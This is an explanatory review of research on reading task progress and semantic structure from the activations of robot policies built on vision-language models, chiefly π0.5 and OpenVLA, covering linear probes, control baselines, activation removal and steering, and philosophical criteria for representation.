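# Do robot policies built on vision-language models still encode task progress and semantic structure?

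## How does a vision-language model become a robot policy, and how are its activations read?

A robot policy is a program that takes the current readings from a robot's cameras and joint sensors and outputs the next movements of its motors. Many researchers now build policies from vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks pretrained on images and text for tasks like captioning pictures and answering questions about them. They train a VLM further to output actions in response to camera images and a written instruction, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). This approach goes back to *RT-2* (2023), a Google DeepMind project that fine-tuned two VLMs on robot data with the actions written as text.

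Researchers build robot policies on vision-language models (VLMs) because a VLM can already tell a pear from a mug, and robot demonstrations are slow to collect. It is less clear how much of that knowledge the finished policy keeps, or whether a policy trained only to copy movements develops some internal measure of how much of the task is left. Researchers study both questions by recording the policy's activations. The policy handles its input as a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, patches of an image, or actions), and an activation is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one token.

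### One pass through π0.5

Much of the evidence on task progress comes from π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). Suppose a robot arm with three cameras receives the instruction "put the pear onto the plate".

π0.5 starts from PaliGemma, a VLM in which a vision encoder called SigLIP feeds a language model called Gemma. According to *PaliGemma* (2024), each image becomes at least 256 tokens, and a linear layer brings them to the width of Gemma's word vectors so that image and text tokens fit into one sequence. The instruction enters as text tokens. π0.5 also rounds the joint state (the angles of the arm and the opening of the gripper) to discrete values and enters it as text. In its predecessor, π0, joint angles bypass the part inherited from the VLM, so that part receives the arm's position only through the cameras.

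That inherited part is the backbone. In π0.5 the language model has 18 layers and gives each token a vector of 2,048 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it:

z^(i+1) = z^i + f^i(z^i),

where z^i is the activation entering layer i and f^i is what the layer computes. Part of f^i is attention, which mixes into each token's vector a weighted sum of information from other tokens. Among images, instruction and joint state the mixing runs in every direction. A patch showing the pear can therefore take up the fact that the instruction names a pear.

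In the household robots that Black and colleagues tested, the model next writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". The original command affects the robot's movements only through that subtask.

The movements come from the action expert, a smaller transformer of 300 million parameters that Physical Intelligence added to the backbone. It produces a chunk of 50 future actions at once by a method called flow matching. In training, the method blends a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε into

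x_s = s·A + (1 − s)·ε, with s between 0 and 1,

and the expert learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstrated chunk. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1 along its predicted direction, after which x is a usable chunk. All ten steps consult the same stored backbone computation. For the robots that run at 50 actions per second, *π0* (2024) gives a schedule of 25 executed actions before the next pass, so a fresh set of backbone activations appears every half second. The chunk length is adjustable: *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a π0.5 set-up with 32 actions.

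When the policy runs, information flows only from the backbone to the action expert, so the backbone's activations depend on the observation and the trained weights, not on the action chunk being generated. During robot training, the only signal that changes π0's backbone is the error in the predicted actions. In the newer π0.6, a "stop gradient" keeps the action expert's errors out of the backbone, which learns from text and tokenised actions instead (*π*0.6*, 2025). π0.6 also uses a different and larger VLM (Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters), so findings about π0.5 do not automatically apply to it.

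### OpenVLA writes its actions as tokens

OpenVLA, the other model that recurs in these studies, has no action expert. Its backbone is Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which receives the joined outputs of two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. Each of the seven action dimensions is split into 256 bins, evenly spaced between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the values in the training data. If forward motion ran from −1 to 1, a command of 0.3 would land in bin 166. The bins replace the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so the model produces a movement by predicting seven tokens, one for each dimension. *OpenVLA* (2024) computes the training loss on those action tokens only.

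OpenVLA's image tokens precede the instruction, and each token in its Llama model can draw only on earlier ones, so the activations at image positions are the same whatever the instruction says. In π0.5, they can change with the instruction. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) states that OpenVLA receives only the current image, with no history. The inputs that Black and colleagues define for π0.5 also cover only the current moment. Neither model receives the elapsed time as input, so any information about task progress in their activations must come from the current scene, the arm's position and the instruction.

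### The training stages that studies compare

A finding about "the VLA" is hard to interpret without knowing the model's training stage. The studies compare checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from three stages: the VLM before any robot data, the VLA after robot pretraining on large mixed datasets, and the VLA after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tasks being tested. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) labels these C0, C1 and C2.

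| Checkpoint | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained VLM | PaliGemma | Prismatic-7B (SigLIP, DINOv2, Llama 2) |
| After robot pretraining | 280,000 steps on robot, subtask and web data with actions as tokens, then 80,000 steps with the action expert (published recipe) | 27 passes through a set of 970,000 robot demonstrations |
| After task fine-tuning | for example, on 5,000 VLABench demonstrations | for example, on LIBERO-Spatial |

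The terms in the original papers do not match this division. Black and colleagues call the two phases of π0.5's training pre-training and post-training, but both come before any later fine-tuning on a benchmark. In *π0*, post-training means adapting the model to one downstream task, which is task fine-tuning in the sense used here.

Three simulated benchmarks supply most of the target tasks:

- LIBERO groups its tasks into suites. LIBERO-Spatial, for instance, has ten commands to put a black bowl on a plate, which differ in where the bowl stands, while LIBERO-10 strings several subgoals together.
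- LIBERO-Pro alters the scenes that policies trained on, to separate skill from memorised layouts.
- VLABench offers ten primary tasks with 500 demonstrations each, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, a flower in a vase or condiment on a dish.

### What imitation does and does not ask for

The core of VLA training is imitation. Given a demonstration, the training procedure adjusts the weights to maximise

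log π(a_t, …, a_(t+H) | o_t, ℓ),

the log-probability of the demonstrator's next actions given the observation o_t and the instruction ℓ. Nothing in this expression refers to the fraction of the task that remains, and nothing in it rewards keeping pears near apples and away from playing cards.

There are still reasons to expect a policy to encode both task progress and semantic structure. Suppose a robot's gripper is over a plate in two frames, holding a pear in one and having just released it in the other. The robot should open the gripper in the first frame and withdraw it in the second, so a policy must distinguish these stages to imitate well. It is not obvious that a single scale of progress from start to finish would also help, since a policy could respond to local cues, such as whether the pear is held or released, without placing them on a common scale. A probe that recovers such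 a scale might be assembling it from those cues.

The VLM already separates objects by category, and training on instructions that name an object favours keeping that separation. Black and colleagues found some behavioural support for this in π0.5, where web knowledge affected the robot's choices, at least for unfamiliar objects. When they removed captioning, question answering and other web data from the training mixture, success on the household tasks did not change significantly, but the robot became much worse at picking the named item when its category was new.

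Robot training can also weaken the semantic structure learned in pretraining. Imitation training gives the model no reason to keep distinctions that never affect an action, and ten tasks with a fixed set of objects require few distinctions. OpenVLA reports that freezing the vision encoder to preserve its web-learned features produced worse policies, and suggests that those features may lack the fine spatial detail needed for control. Robot training has to change some of what the model learned, and the changes may not preserve how it was organised.

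π0.5 is an impure test of all this, because imitation is not its whole curriculum. During robot pretraining its developers also trained it to name the current subtask, draw boxes around relevant objects, and caption web images. The subtask labels come close to teaching it the stage of a task. The web data asks for object categories outright. If either turns up in its activations, imitation alone cannot take the credit. OpenVLA, with its loss on action tokens only, is the cleaner case.

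### Reading activations with a linear probe

The standard tool for reading a policy's activations is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activation coordinates fitted to predict a chosen quantity while the policy stays frozen. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on π0.5.

They ran recorded VLABench demonstrations through the model and saved the activations at every layer. Each frame produces hundreds of token vectors per layer, which they averaged into one vector z of 2,048 numbers. Image tokens dominate this average. With three cameras at 256 tokens each, an instruction of a dozen tokens makes up under 2 per cent of it, though in deeper layers the image tokens may also carry the instruction's content. Shi and colleagues average image and text tokens both together and separately, so that they can compare how each kind is arranged,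 using a similarity score called CKA.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then labeled each frame with the fraction of the demonstration remaining. For frame t of a demonstration that ends at frame T, this is 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The label requires no human annotation, but it measures time rather than task progress, so it keeps falling even if the robot pauses over the pear for two seconds.

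The probe is then

prediction = w·z + b,

with 2,048 weights in w and one offset b. The fit minimises the average absolute difference between prediction and label. One fifth of the demonstrations stay out of the fit and serve as the test, and the split runs between whole demonstrations, never between frames of the same one. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on frame 101 after training on frames 100 and 102 could score well by memory. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, split by episode for the same reason when they trained probes for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, on OpenVLA's activations.

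One limit of this set-up is that Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their frames from the dataset used to train the fine-tuned policy. The demonstrations held out to test the probe were therefore part of the policy's training data.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have two coordinates instead of 2,048, and let the fitted probe have w = (0.5, −0.25) and b = 0.5. A held-out demonstration of five frames might give:

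| Frame | z | Label 1 − t/4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.0) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.4) | 0.00 | 0.10 |

For frame 0 the sum is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The usual score for such predictions is R², which compares the probe with a lazy rival that always answers with the average label:

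R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean).

Here the probe's squared errors add up to 0.025, while predicting 0.5 every time gives a total of 0.625. So R² = 1 − 0.025/0.625 = 0.96, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no better than always predicting 0.5.

Despite its name, R² is not a square when computed on new data, so it can be negative. Suppose the same probe is applied to a different task in which the second coordinate is 4 units lower throughout. Every prediction rises by 1, to 1.9, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1. The squared errors now sum to 5.225, and R² is 1 − 8.36 = −7.36. The predictions still fall steadily from the first frame to the last, so the probe has the order right but the level badly wrong. A probe's predictions can therefore follow a usable trend on an unfamiliar task even when R² is negative.

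Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one probe to predict task progress from π0.5's activations and another to predict it from the raw observations. They fitted both on 50 demonstrations of the condiment task and tested them on 100 from outside the training distribution. The activation probe reached an R² of 0.807. The raw-observation probe scored −2,627.7, with an average error of about 12, even though progress only ranges from 0 to 1. They concluded that progress is not linearly recoverable from raw observations, but the score mostly reflects how poorly that probe extrapolated to new scenes. The observations must contain the progress information, since the policy computes its activations from them. The network has at most put that information into a form that a linear probe can read.

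A quantity is decodable if a probe predicts it on held-out data. It can be decodable even if the probe relies on a simpler cue, such as arm pose, or the policy does not use the decoded information.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common metric for predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a rollout (one attempt by the policy acting on its own) is going wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and 1.0 means that every positive case scores higher than every negative one.

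## What would show that a policy represents its progress through a task?

The remaining fraction, 1 − t/T, is one of the labels researchers use for progress. These labels differ even at ordinary moments in a task, so a probe can predict one well and another badly. Accurate prediction shows only that the activations carry the information, and people who say that a policy "represents" its progress usually mean more than that.

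### Labels for progress

Suppose that in demonstration A, a robot puts a pear on a plate in ten seconds while its camera records ten frames per second. At three seconds the arm hangs above the pear with the gripper open. It descends, grasps the pear at four seconds and rises, so at five seconds its joints are back at the angles they had at three. It releases the pear over the plate at nine seconds and then withdraws. In demonstration B, the operator makes the same movements but stops for five seconds just after lifting the pear, so the recording lasts fifteen seconds. Attempt C is like A until the release, when the pear rolls off the plate.

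The remaining fraction at three seconds is 0.70 in A and 0.80 in B, although the two frames look the same. The fraction also drops from 0.67 to 0.33 during the pause in B, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this side effect of measuring time. Using this label also means assuming that the attempt succeeds, since it would fall to 0 in attempt C just as it does in A.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, needed a label that covers failures, because they worked with 1,400 successful and failed attempts at tasks from the LIBERO-Goal suite. For a successful attempt of T frames they set

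v_t = γ^(T−1−t), with γ = 0.99,

and for a failed attempt v_t = 0 at every frame. The label rises towards the end of a success and reaches 1 at the last frame. They call it value-like, after the value functions of reinforcement learning, which give the reward that a policy can expect from a state onwards. It is not itself an expectation, because it records how one particular attempt turned out.

At five seconds this label is 0.61 in A, 0.37 in B and 0 in C, although the camera image is the same in all three. If a dataset contained only A and C, the guess with the smallest squared error for that frame would be 0.31, which combines how soon success comes with how likely it is. The label also depends on pace because the exponent counts frames, so 100 extra frames before the finish multiply the label by about 0.37.

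A coarser option is to divide the task into phases such as reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. The whole pause in B is then labeled carrying. But a frame just after the lift and one just above the plate also get the same label, and somebody has to decide where carrying begins.

Subgoal predicates are the yes-or-no facts that Lu and colleagues probed for in OpenVLA. They depend less on the annotator's judgment because a simulator can check them. But a single predicate doesn't measure progress, because it can have the same value early and late in a task. "The gripper holds the pear" is false both before the grasp and after the release. In a task that begins and ends with the drawer closed, "the drawer is open" is false at both points.

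| Moment | Remaining fraction | Value-like target | Phase | Gripper holds pear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 s, above the pear | 0.70 | 0.50 | reaching | no |
| A, 5 s, same arm pose | 0.50 | 0.61 | carrying | yes |
| A, 9.5 s, withdrawing | 0.05 | 0.96 | releasing | no |
| B, 5 s, pause begins | 0.67 | 0.37 | carrying | yes |
| B, 10 s, pause ends | 0.33 | 0.61 | carrying | yes |
| C, 5 s, will fail later | undefined | 0 | carrying | yes |

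Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, a benchmark for VLMs by a different group, combined steps with time. They fix a progress score at each key step of a demonstration and interpolate between neighbouring steps:

p = p_j + δ(p_(j+1) − p_j),

where δ is the position of the frame between step j and the next, from 0 to 1. If the grasp counts as 40 per cent and the release as 90, the pause in B moves the score from 45 to 70 per cent. It no longer distorts the labels before the grasp or after the release, but within a segment the clock still sets the score. The benchmark also has an answer for frames that do not fit the demonstration at all, "N/A". The remaining fraction has no such option, and a probe fitted to it will return a number for any frame whatsoever.

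### What a single frame leaves open

Even without history or a clock, π0.5 and OpenVLA receive enough information to distinguish the two frames in A that have the same arm pose. One image shows a pear on the table and the other shows a pear in the gripper, and π0.5 also receives the gripper's opening as text. A probe given only the arm's angles could not tell the two frames apart.

The fifty frames of B's pause, however, are identical apart from camera noise, so the policy computes the same activations for them and a probe has to give them all the same number. If the probe is fitted to minimise absolute error, as in Bhardwaj and colleagues' work, the best number is the median of the frames' labels, here 0.5.

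This costs the probe surprisingly little. The labels in B spread evenly between 1 and 0, which gives them a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The pause takes up a third of the frames, and within it the labels have a variance of only 0.0093. A probe that was exact everywhere else and answered 0.5 throughout the pause would score

R² = 1 − (1/3 × 0.0093)/0.083 ≈ 0.96.

Even a five-second stop in a fifteen-second recording barely lowers the score of a probe that doesn't use elapsed time. And if all demonstrations follow similar paths at similar speeds, the arm's position indicates elapsed time as well as a clock would. Pauses, detours and attempts at different speeds can therefore show whether a probe is reading the scene or the time, but average accuracy on smooth demonstrations cannot.

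In some tasks, a single frame does not show how far the task has progressed. One VLABench task is to pick up a condiment and pour it over a dish. Unless the poured condiment is visible, an upright bottle above the dish looks the same before and after pouring. A policy without memory cannot encode the difference, so no probe can detect it.

*ProgressLM* suggests that models can estimate task progress partly by matching images. Zhang, Qian and colleagues showed 14 VLMs a demonstration and one later observation, and asked how far the task had progressed. GPT-5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true order when the demonstration was a series of images, but only 0.56 when it was a list of written steps. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.51 when the demonstration and the observation were from different camera angles. Probes on robot policies are usually trained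 and tested on frames from the same cameras, so they could score well largely because the test frames resemble earlier ones.

### From correlation to control

Bhardwaj and colleagues arrange the possible evidence in three steps: weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability. All three start from a linear probe φ with weights w and a quantity ζ, and the first two use the probe's average loss, or risk, over K frames:

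R(φ; D) = (1/K) Σ L(φ(z_k), ζ_k).

*Weak decodability* means that this risk is low on held-out frames from the same distribution as the probe's training data. The running example is the height of the object named in the instruction. If every instruction in the data names the red mug, a probe that tracks the red mug's height will pass this test even if the instruction has no effect on its output.

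*Strong decodability* asks for low risk after a change 𝒯 to something on which ζ depends. The test set becomes

D_𝒯 = {(z(𝒯(x_k)), ζ(𝒯(x_k)))},

and the definition requires the same probe, without retraining. When the instruction changes from "pick up the red mug" to "pick up the blue bowl", the output should switch to the height of the bowl.

A simulator can supply the correct height after the change, but often not the correct progress. If the arm is carrying a pear when the instruction changes to an apple, the robot may be further from finishing than at the start, because it first has to put the pear down. Bhardwaj and colleagues set the remaining fraction to 1 for every such instruction swap and describe this as a proxy. Passing their test therefore shows that a probe responds to the instruction, but not that its estimate is correct. Other changes have clearer answers. Moving the pear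 back to the table in a late frame should raise the remaining fraction, and holding a scene still for five seconds should leave it unchanged.

*Steerability* concerns the policy's own use of the signal. The experimenter edits the activation so that the probe's output shifts by the desired amount,

z̃ = z + [(ζ(𝒯(x)) − ζ(x)) / ‖w‖²] w,

and lets the policy continue from there. The risk is now the average distance between the actions after this edit, π̃_k, and the actions that the policy produces when the input really has changed, π*_k:

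R_S = (1/K) Σ d(π̃_k, π*_k).

The edit has to make the robot move as it would in the later or earlier scene, not just change the readings of probes at later layers.

The toy probe from the previous section, with w = (0.5, −0.25) and b = 0.5, shows a weakness of this test. Frame 2 had the activation (0.2, 0.4) and an output of 0.50. To lower the output to 0.25, the formula subtracts 0.8·w, which gives (−0.2, 0.6). The real next frame had the activation (−0.2, 0.4). The edit reaches the target output at an activation that no real frame produced, because it moves along w, the direction the probe measures, and real activations need not move along w as the task advances.

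A failure to steer is weak evidence that the policy does not use progress information, because the policy might read the same information from another direction or recompute it from the image tokens at a later layer. Bhardwaj and colleagues' attempt at steering failed, but they tried only one direction at one layer and describe the result as narrow.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Probing has been used, and criticised, for longer in the study of language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the representations it reads. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "dog" might have tag 17 wherever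 it appeared. Knowledge of language doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only identify the word and memorise its tag.

They called the gap between real and control accuracy *selectivity*. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). A probe for task progress could likewise score highest on a layer that isn't the most selective.

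Bhardwaj and colleagues borrowed the idea and trained probes of increasing size on shuffled progress labels. But they permuted the labels freely over all frames, whereas Hewitt and Liang's task was learnable because each word had a fixed tag. No probe can beat a constant guess at freely shuffled labels on held-out demonstrations. A gap in held-out performance between true and shuffled labels therefore shows only that the true labels are predictable, and doesn't rule out that the probe predicts them from arm pose or time.

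A control for time has to preserve timing and scramble everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers an example from language models that write out their reasoning. The probes there predict whether patching a given hidden state into the model will succeed, and success is more common for states from early in the chain. One control assigns the same random label to all states at a given position, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had picked up something besides position.

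The pattern does not carry over to the remaining fraction, because that label is a position in time. Among frames with the same t, it varies only with T, the length of the recording. The value-like target does vary among frames with the same t, so Zhang, Nie and colleagues pair frames from the same task and timestep whose labels differ by at least 0.20. They then count how often the probe gives the higher score to the frame with the higher label. Knowing the task or the timestep does not help rank the two frames in a pair.

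Differences in pace can still help a probe order frames correctly. Suppose two attempts both succeed, one after 80 frames and the other after 140. At frame 50 their labels are 0.75 and 0.41, far enough apart to make a pair, so a correct ordering may mean that the probe distinguishes a fast attempt from a slow one rather than a success from a failure. The shuffled comparison is also less informative than it looks, because it randomly swaps which frame of a pair counts as the higher, and any probe would then score about 50 per cent.

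*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks because predicting random tags is a trivial problem, unlike language, and the best model for it only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.5 per cent on random tags. That score implied that it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that a model may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. This clearly applies to robot policies. If each arm pose were assigned a random number, a probe could easily predict the number from activations that encode the pose, so a good score would reflect the policy as well as the probe.

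Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, collects several further problems:

- Even networks with random weights yield features from which a probe can extract a good deal, so the score from a trained network needs a random one beside it.
- Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues favoured the most complex probe, as the best estimate of the information present. Others prefer a linear one, because they want to know what is easy to extract.
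- The experimenter chooses the property beforehand, so a probe may find a scale of progress that it has itself put together from local cues.

Linear probes suit robot policies better than more powerful probes do, because a policy can make the information in its inputs easier to decode but cannot add to it.

### Taking the information out

Belinkov's main criticism is that the probe has no connection to the model once the activations are recorded. The review cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained language models on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models.

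Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the model's activations and observing the effect. They fit a linear classifier to predict the property, then project the activations onto the subspace that the classifier doesn't use. They repeat this with new classifiers until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the model on the reduced activations.

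They tried this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. With all words visible, BERT reproduced the right word 94.1 per cent of the time. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered this to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7. A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing that information left word prediction at 94.2 per cent, slightly above the 94.0 that BERT scored on that dataset beforehand. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six is a small number for such a claim.

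Removing a property can also remove other information. To erase grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to take out 738 directions, nearly all of BERT's 768. Accuracy fell to 7 per cent, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12 per cent. They then gave the model the true value of the erased property and retrained the later layers. This restored performance for parts of speech but recovered only 74 per cent for dependencies, a sign that the procedure had destroyed other information too.

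Belinkov contrasts these results with an intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment improved the model's subject-verb agreement, so in this case the model was using the information that the probe decoded.

For a robot policy, the experimenter would replace the classifiers with linear regressions on progress and apply the projection to every token, not just to the average on which the probe was trained. They would then compare the policy's actions after this removal with its actions after removing the same number of random directions. Progress in the pear task is closely related to whether the gripper holds the pear, so a projection that erases progress will probably also damage information about the grip, and the robot might fail simply because it has lost that information. Restoring only the progress value,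 as Elazar and colleagues did with their linguistic properties, would help show which loss caused the failure.

### When does information count as representation?

In machine learning, "representation" often means nothing more than an activation. Philosophers have mostly asked for more, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned their demands into conditions that one can test with probes. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

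- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that internal states represent something when they have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and are used in internal processes that serve a task or function. In an artificial network, that function most obviously comes from training. Harding notes that pretraining and fine-tuning have different objectives, which makes the function harder to identify, and a VLA goes through more training stages than most language models. Information about progress might be in the backbone because it once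 helped to caption pictures, but have no function in moving the arm.

A less demanding standard is also defensible. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes informational theories in the tradition of Fred Dretske, on which carrying information about the world is the core of representing it. On these theories, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, and there is no special obstacle to a language model, or presumably a robot policy, having representations.

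The purely informational notion, on which a state represents whatever it correlates with, is too permissive. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, points out that on this notion a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The notion also doesn't settle what a state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so it represents all of them. An activation that correlates with the remaining fraction will likewise correlate with the position of the pear and the angle of the elbow.

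Baker and colleagues describe a middle level between containing information and using it, where the information is useful and in a usable format. The retina's output, for example, contains an object's identity, but the brain has to process that output further before a linear readout can find the identity. They treat linear decoding as the standard test for this middle level, but the test doesn't show whether the system uses the information. They describe a state with relevant, easily decodable information that the system never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

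Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels because different projects need different ones, which seems right for robots. An operator who wants an alarm for stalled tasks can use a linear readout of progress even if the decoded information does not affect the policy's actions. But decodability is not enough to support the claim that the robot let go of the pear *because* it represented the task as nearly finished, since that claim explains an action.

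A separate disagreement is whether the criteria should include the possibility of error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses it to distinguish representations, which may be false, from information in the sense of what one can learn from a thing's causal history, which is always true. A thermometer can be wrong because its function is to show the temperature, but a warm rock cannot be wrong because it has no such function. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing.

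| Criterion | What it would take to show it in a robot policy |
|---|---|
| Information | A probe predicts the stage of held-out attempts better than probes on time, arm pose, task identity or a random network |
| Usable format | A linear probe is enough, and it keeps working when the scene or the instruction changes |
| Use | Removing or editing the information changes the actions in the way that a different stage of the task would |
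| Misrepresentation | In some frames the readout is wrong, the robot acts in line with the wrong value, and correcting the activation corrects the action |

The last experiment is the most demanding and probably the most convincing. Suppose the gripper closes beside the pear and misses it, but the robot still moves to the plate and opens its fingers there. If "carrying" can be decoded from the activations throughout that movement, and editing them to encode "reaching" sends the arm back to the pear, it is hard to deny that the policy represented the stage of the task but had it wrong.

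The test requires a label for where the robot actually was in the task. For an attempt that never succeeds, the remaining fraction is undefined, and the value-like target is 0 in every frame, even before anything went wrong. That leaves the simulator's record of whether the gripper held the pear.

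## Can task progress be read from the activations of a fine-tuned policy?

Task progress can be read from the activations of a fine-tuned π0.5, at least on tasks that also supplied the probe's training data. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied a π0.5 checkpoint fine-tuned on all 5,000 VLABench demonstrations. A linear probe on its early activations predicted the fraction remaining in held-out demonstrations with an R² of 0.95. If the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error is about 0.065, or two thirds of a second in a ten-second demonstration.

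### Which layers give the best readout

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one probe for each layer in all three parts of the policy (the vision encoder, the Gemma language model and the action expert). They trained each probe for 300 passes through its training activations and kept the version with the lowest error on the held-out demonstrations. They also computed the reported score on those demonstrations, which makes it optimistic, though probably only slightly, because a linear probe has only 2,049 trainable parameters.

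The error was lowest in the early layers of the vision encoder and the first few layers of Gemma. The R² of 0.95 comes from Gemma's layer 0, the input to its first layer. Even if layer 0 instead means the first layer's output, attention could have combined the images with the instruction only once. The probe is therefore reading mostly the vision encoder's output, which encodes where the arm is, what the gripper holds and which objects have moved.

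The policy may still encode task progress in later layers, even though the probes' error is higher there. Image tokens dominate the average that the probes read, so information held by a few text tokens would hardly show up. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a case in MolmoBot, an open-weight VLA. A linear readout could track the target object's position from the instruction tokens and the final token, best at layers 18 to 21, while the image patches carried little of this information at any layer. Nobody has yet published the same token-by-token comparison for task progress in π0.5.

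### Larger probes

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared probes trained on true and shuffled labels at the first Gemma layer. Each probe had one hidden layer of 32 to 1,024 units, and the largest had about 2.1 million weights. The probes trained on true labels had much lower error, even at the largest sizes.

This gap was almost guaranteed, because no probe can do better than a constant guess on freely shuffled labels, and a constant guess has an average error of 0.25 when the labels are evenly spread. Comparing the linear probe with the larger ones on the true labels would be more useful, because a small difference would mean that the information is already in a linear form. A larger probe could improve only slightly on an R² of 0.95.

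### From demonstrations to the policy's own attempts

The demonstrations in these tests all came from the policy's fine-tuning data. When the policy acts on its own, the arm reaches positions that no demonstrator visited and moves at a different pace. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested probes on rollouts in *Progress Probes P²*. They chose six VLABench tasks on which the fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded reasonably often, used 50 demonstrations of each to train and validate a probe, and collected 600 rollouts, half of them successful.

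On the successful rollouts, the probe reached an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for a probe on PaliGemma with no robot training. If the labels are evenly spread, an R² of 0.83 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12, nearly twice the error implied by 0.95. The gap between 0.95 and 0.83 does not measure how much accuracy drops from demonstrations to rollouts, because the two experiments trained their probes on different sets of demonstrations.

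The result shows that progress can also be read from frames outside the policy's training data. It is weaker evidence about which information the probe uses, because a successful rollout usually follows a path and timing similar to a demonstration's. A single average over all successful rollouts also doesn't show how well the probe did on unusually slow ones. Failed rollouts have no remaining fraction to predict, so Bhardwaj and colleagues used the probe on them to detect failure, which is a separate task from decoding progress.

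### Transfer to tasks the probe was not trained on

To test whether tasks share a scale of progress, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on some of the ten VLABench tasks and tested them on the rest. They tried every possible combination of one to nine training tasks, 1,022 in all.

With one training task, the mean R² on the other tasks was about 0.05, hardly better than always guessing the average label. It rose to about 0.37 with three training tasks and then levelled off. The highest R² for any combination of training tasks was about 0.39 with one task, 0.71 with two and 0.85 with eight. But some combinations had a negative R², however many training tasks were used.

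The mean is a better guide than the maximum to performance on a new task. Finding the best combination of training tasks requires labeled demonstrations of the test tasks, which someone with a new task does not have. With eight tasks in training, only the remaining two are used for testing, so 0.85 is the highest score among 45 possible test pairs. Scores on two tasks vary more than scores on nine, so the maximum would tend to rise with the number of training tasks even if the probes did not improve. The smaller tests may also explain why the results spread out more when nearly all the tasks are in training.

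The mean is also a weak summary because R² has no lower limit, so a few very bad combinations can pull it down. Nine combinations at 0.7 and one at −2.6 would average 0.37. The actual results look somewhat like this, with most combinations above zero and a long tail below it. That tail is the main problem for someone who wants to rely on the readout, and adding training tasks did not remove it.

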